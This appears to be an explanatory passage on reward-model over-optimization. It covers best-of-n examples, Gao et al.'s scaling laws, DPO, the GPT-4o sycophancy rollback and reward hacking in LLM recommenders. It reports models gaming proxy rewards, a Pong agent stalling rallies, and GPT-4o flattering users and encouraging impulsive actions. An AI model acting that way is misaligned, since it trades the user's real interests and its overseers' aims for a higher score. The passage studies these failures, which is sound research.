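The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the true score has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5. Then, on average, two thirds of any lead in the score is real and the rest is error. Picking answers with higher scores keeps raising the true quality, but by less than the score rises.

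Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, whose true scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining answer has a true score of −3, but the reward model gives it 10. A simple way to use the reward model is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

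| Answers to choose from | Chance that a bad one is among them | Average score from the reward model | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |

The reward model's score keeps rising, while the true score rises and then falls. An accuracy test on random pairs would hardly reveal the problem, because the reward model orders 99.8% of them correctly.

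### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern, known as over-optimization, in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human votes would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90% of the pairs. They optimized answers against each smaller model by best-of-n or reinforcement learning and tracked the true score.

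Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized language model and the original. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the true score followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-n

d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

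Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than guessing. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data didn't. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping training early, since it didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

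They found no simple formula for the effect of data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They assume that true scores are independent and normally distributed, and prove that with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

The first limit arises because a developer has evidence only about answers in the data, and the best answer in a larger set is only slightly better. If ln M sets the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 25%. The formula also suggests optimizing further as the data grows, with K increasing in step with ln M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

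Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. A curve based on √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest true score. When random noise following the Bradley-Terry formula changed a third of the labels, the curve still explained about 95%.

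The evidence that extra data brings slowly diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. With the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well as the square root, and with noisy votes it fitted slightly better. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, whereas reinforcement learning can produce answers that the original model would almost never write. They leave tests with reinforcement learning and with human votes to future work.

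DPO trains without a separate reward model but still over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true scores. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't prevent the decline in win rates, and may have made it worse.

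Collecting fresh votes during training helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the software playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, each new round of feedback slows over-optimization but brings a smaller gain than the one before. The survey also reports that reward models that reason in writing before giving a score do better on validation tests than versions that answer directly, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers use these models to train a language model.

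### Thumbs-up as a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

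The tests before release had mostly looked good. The small group of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It changed the model's instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

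The episode differs from the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the reward model predicted the simulated judge's preferences inaccurately. Here, the reward may have measured users' approval quite accurately, since users in the A/B test did approve. But approval of a single answer wasn't what OpenAI ultimately wanted. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither more votes of the same kind nor a better curve for turning votes into scores would have corrected the mistake.

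OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, it had released several changes together, and in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. Thumbs ratings also judge single answers rather than compare them, so the episode is evidence about training on approval in general, not about the Bradley-Terry formula in particular.

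### Recommenders trained on predicted taste

Developers have begun to train language models to recommend products, using another recommender's scores as the reward. The scores come from collaborative filtering, which uses the histories of many users to predict what one user will like. Li, Li and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* that this training can make the recommendations much more alike, even when accuracy hardly changes.

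Li and colleagues used data on beauty and sports products from Amazon. They first trained a language model to predict each user's next item, then trained it on the collaborative-filtering scores. They counted how many products ranked first for at least one user. The hit rate is the share of users whose actual next item was among the top ten recommendations.

| Reward | Beauty, different first choices | Beauty, hit rate | Sports, different first choices | Sports, hit rate |
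|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item's average score only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Score minus the item's average | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| The same, rescaled for each item | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

The loss of variety appeared only when the language model was trained on the scores. When Li and colleagues ranked products directly by the scores, 3,407 different beauty products and 1,356 sports products ranked first for at least one person.

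To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into the item's average across users and each user's difference from that average. Training on the average alone left almost no variety, while removing the average restored much or all of it. A likely reason is that an item with a high average earns a good reward for nearly every user, so training repeatedly pushes the recommender toward that item, whereas matching individual tastes requires a different adjustment for each user. A chatbot could similarly learn a habit such as flattery if that habit earned a higher score on most prompts, although the study tested only recommenders.

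Their fix changes the reward itself by subtracting each item's average. This can change which product scores highest for a user, unlike subtracting a constant from all the scores for one prompt. It also lowered the hit rate for beauty products from 8.4% to 8.1%. Making the penalty on KL divergence ten times stronger barely helped, with 847 different first choices for beauty and 192 for sports.

Li and colleagues found the same narrowing with four kinds of collaborative-filtering model. One of them, which learned to predict clicks on single items instead of comparing pairs, produced only 43 different first choices for sports products.
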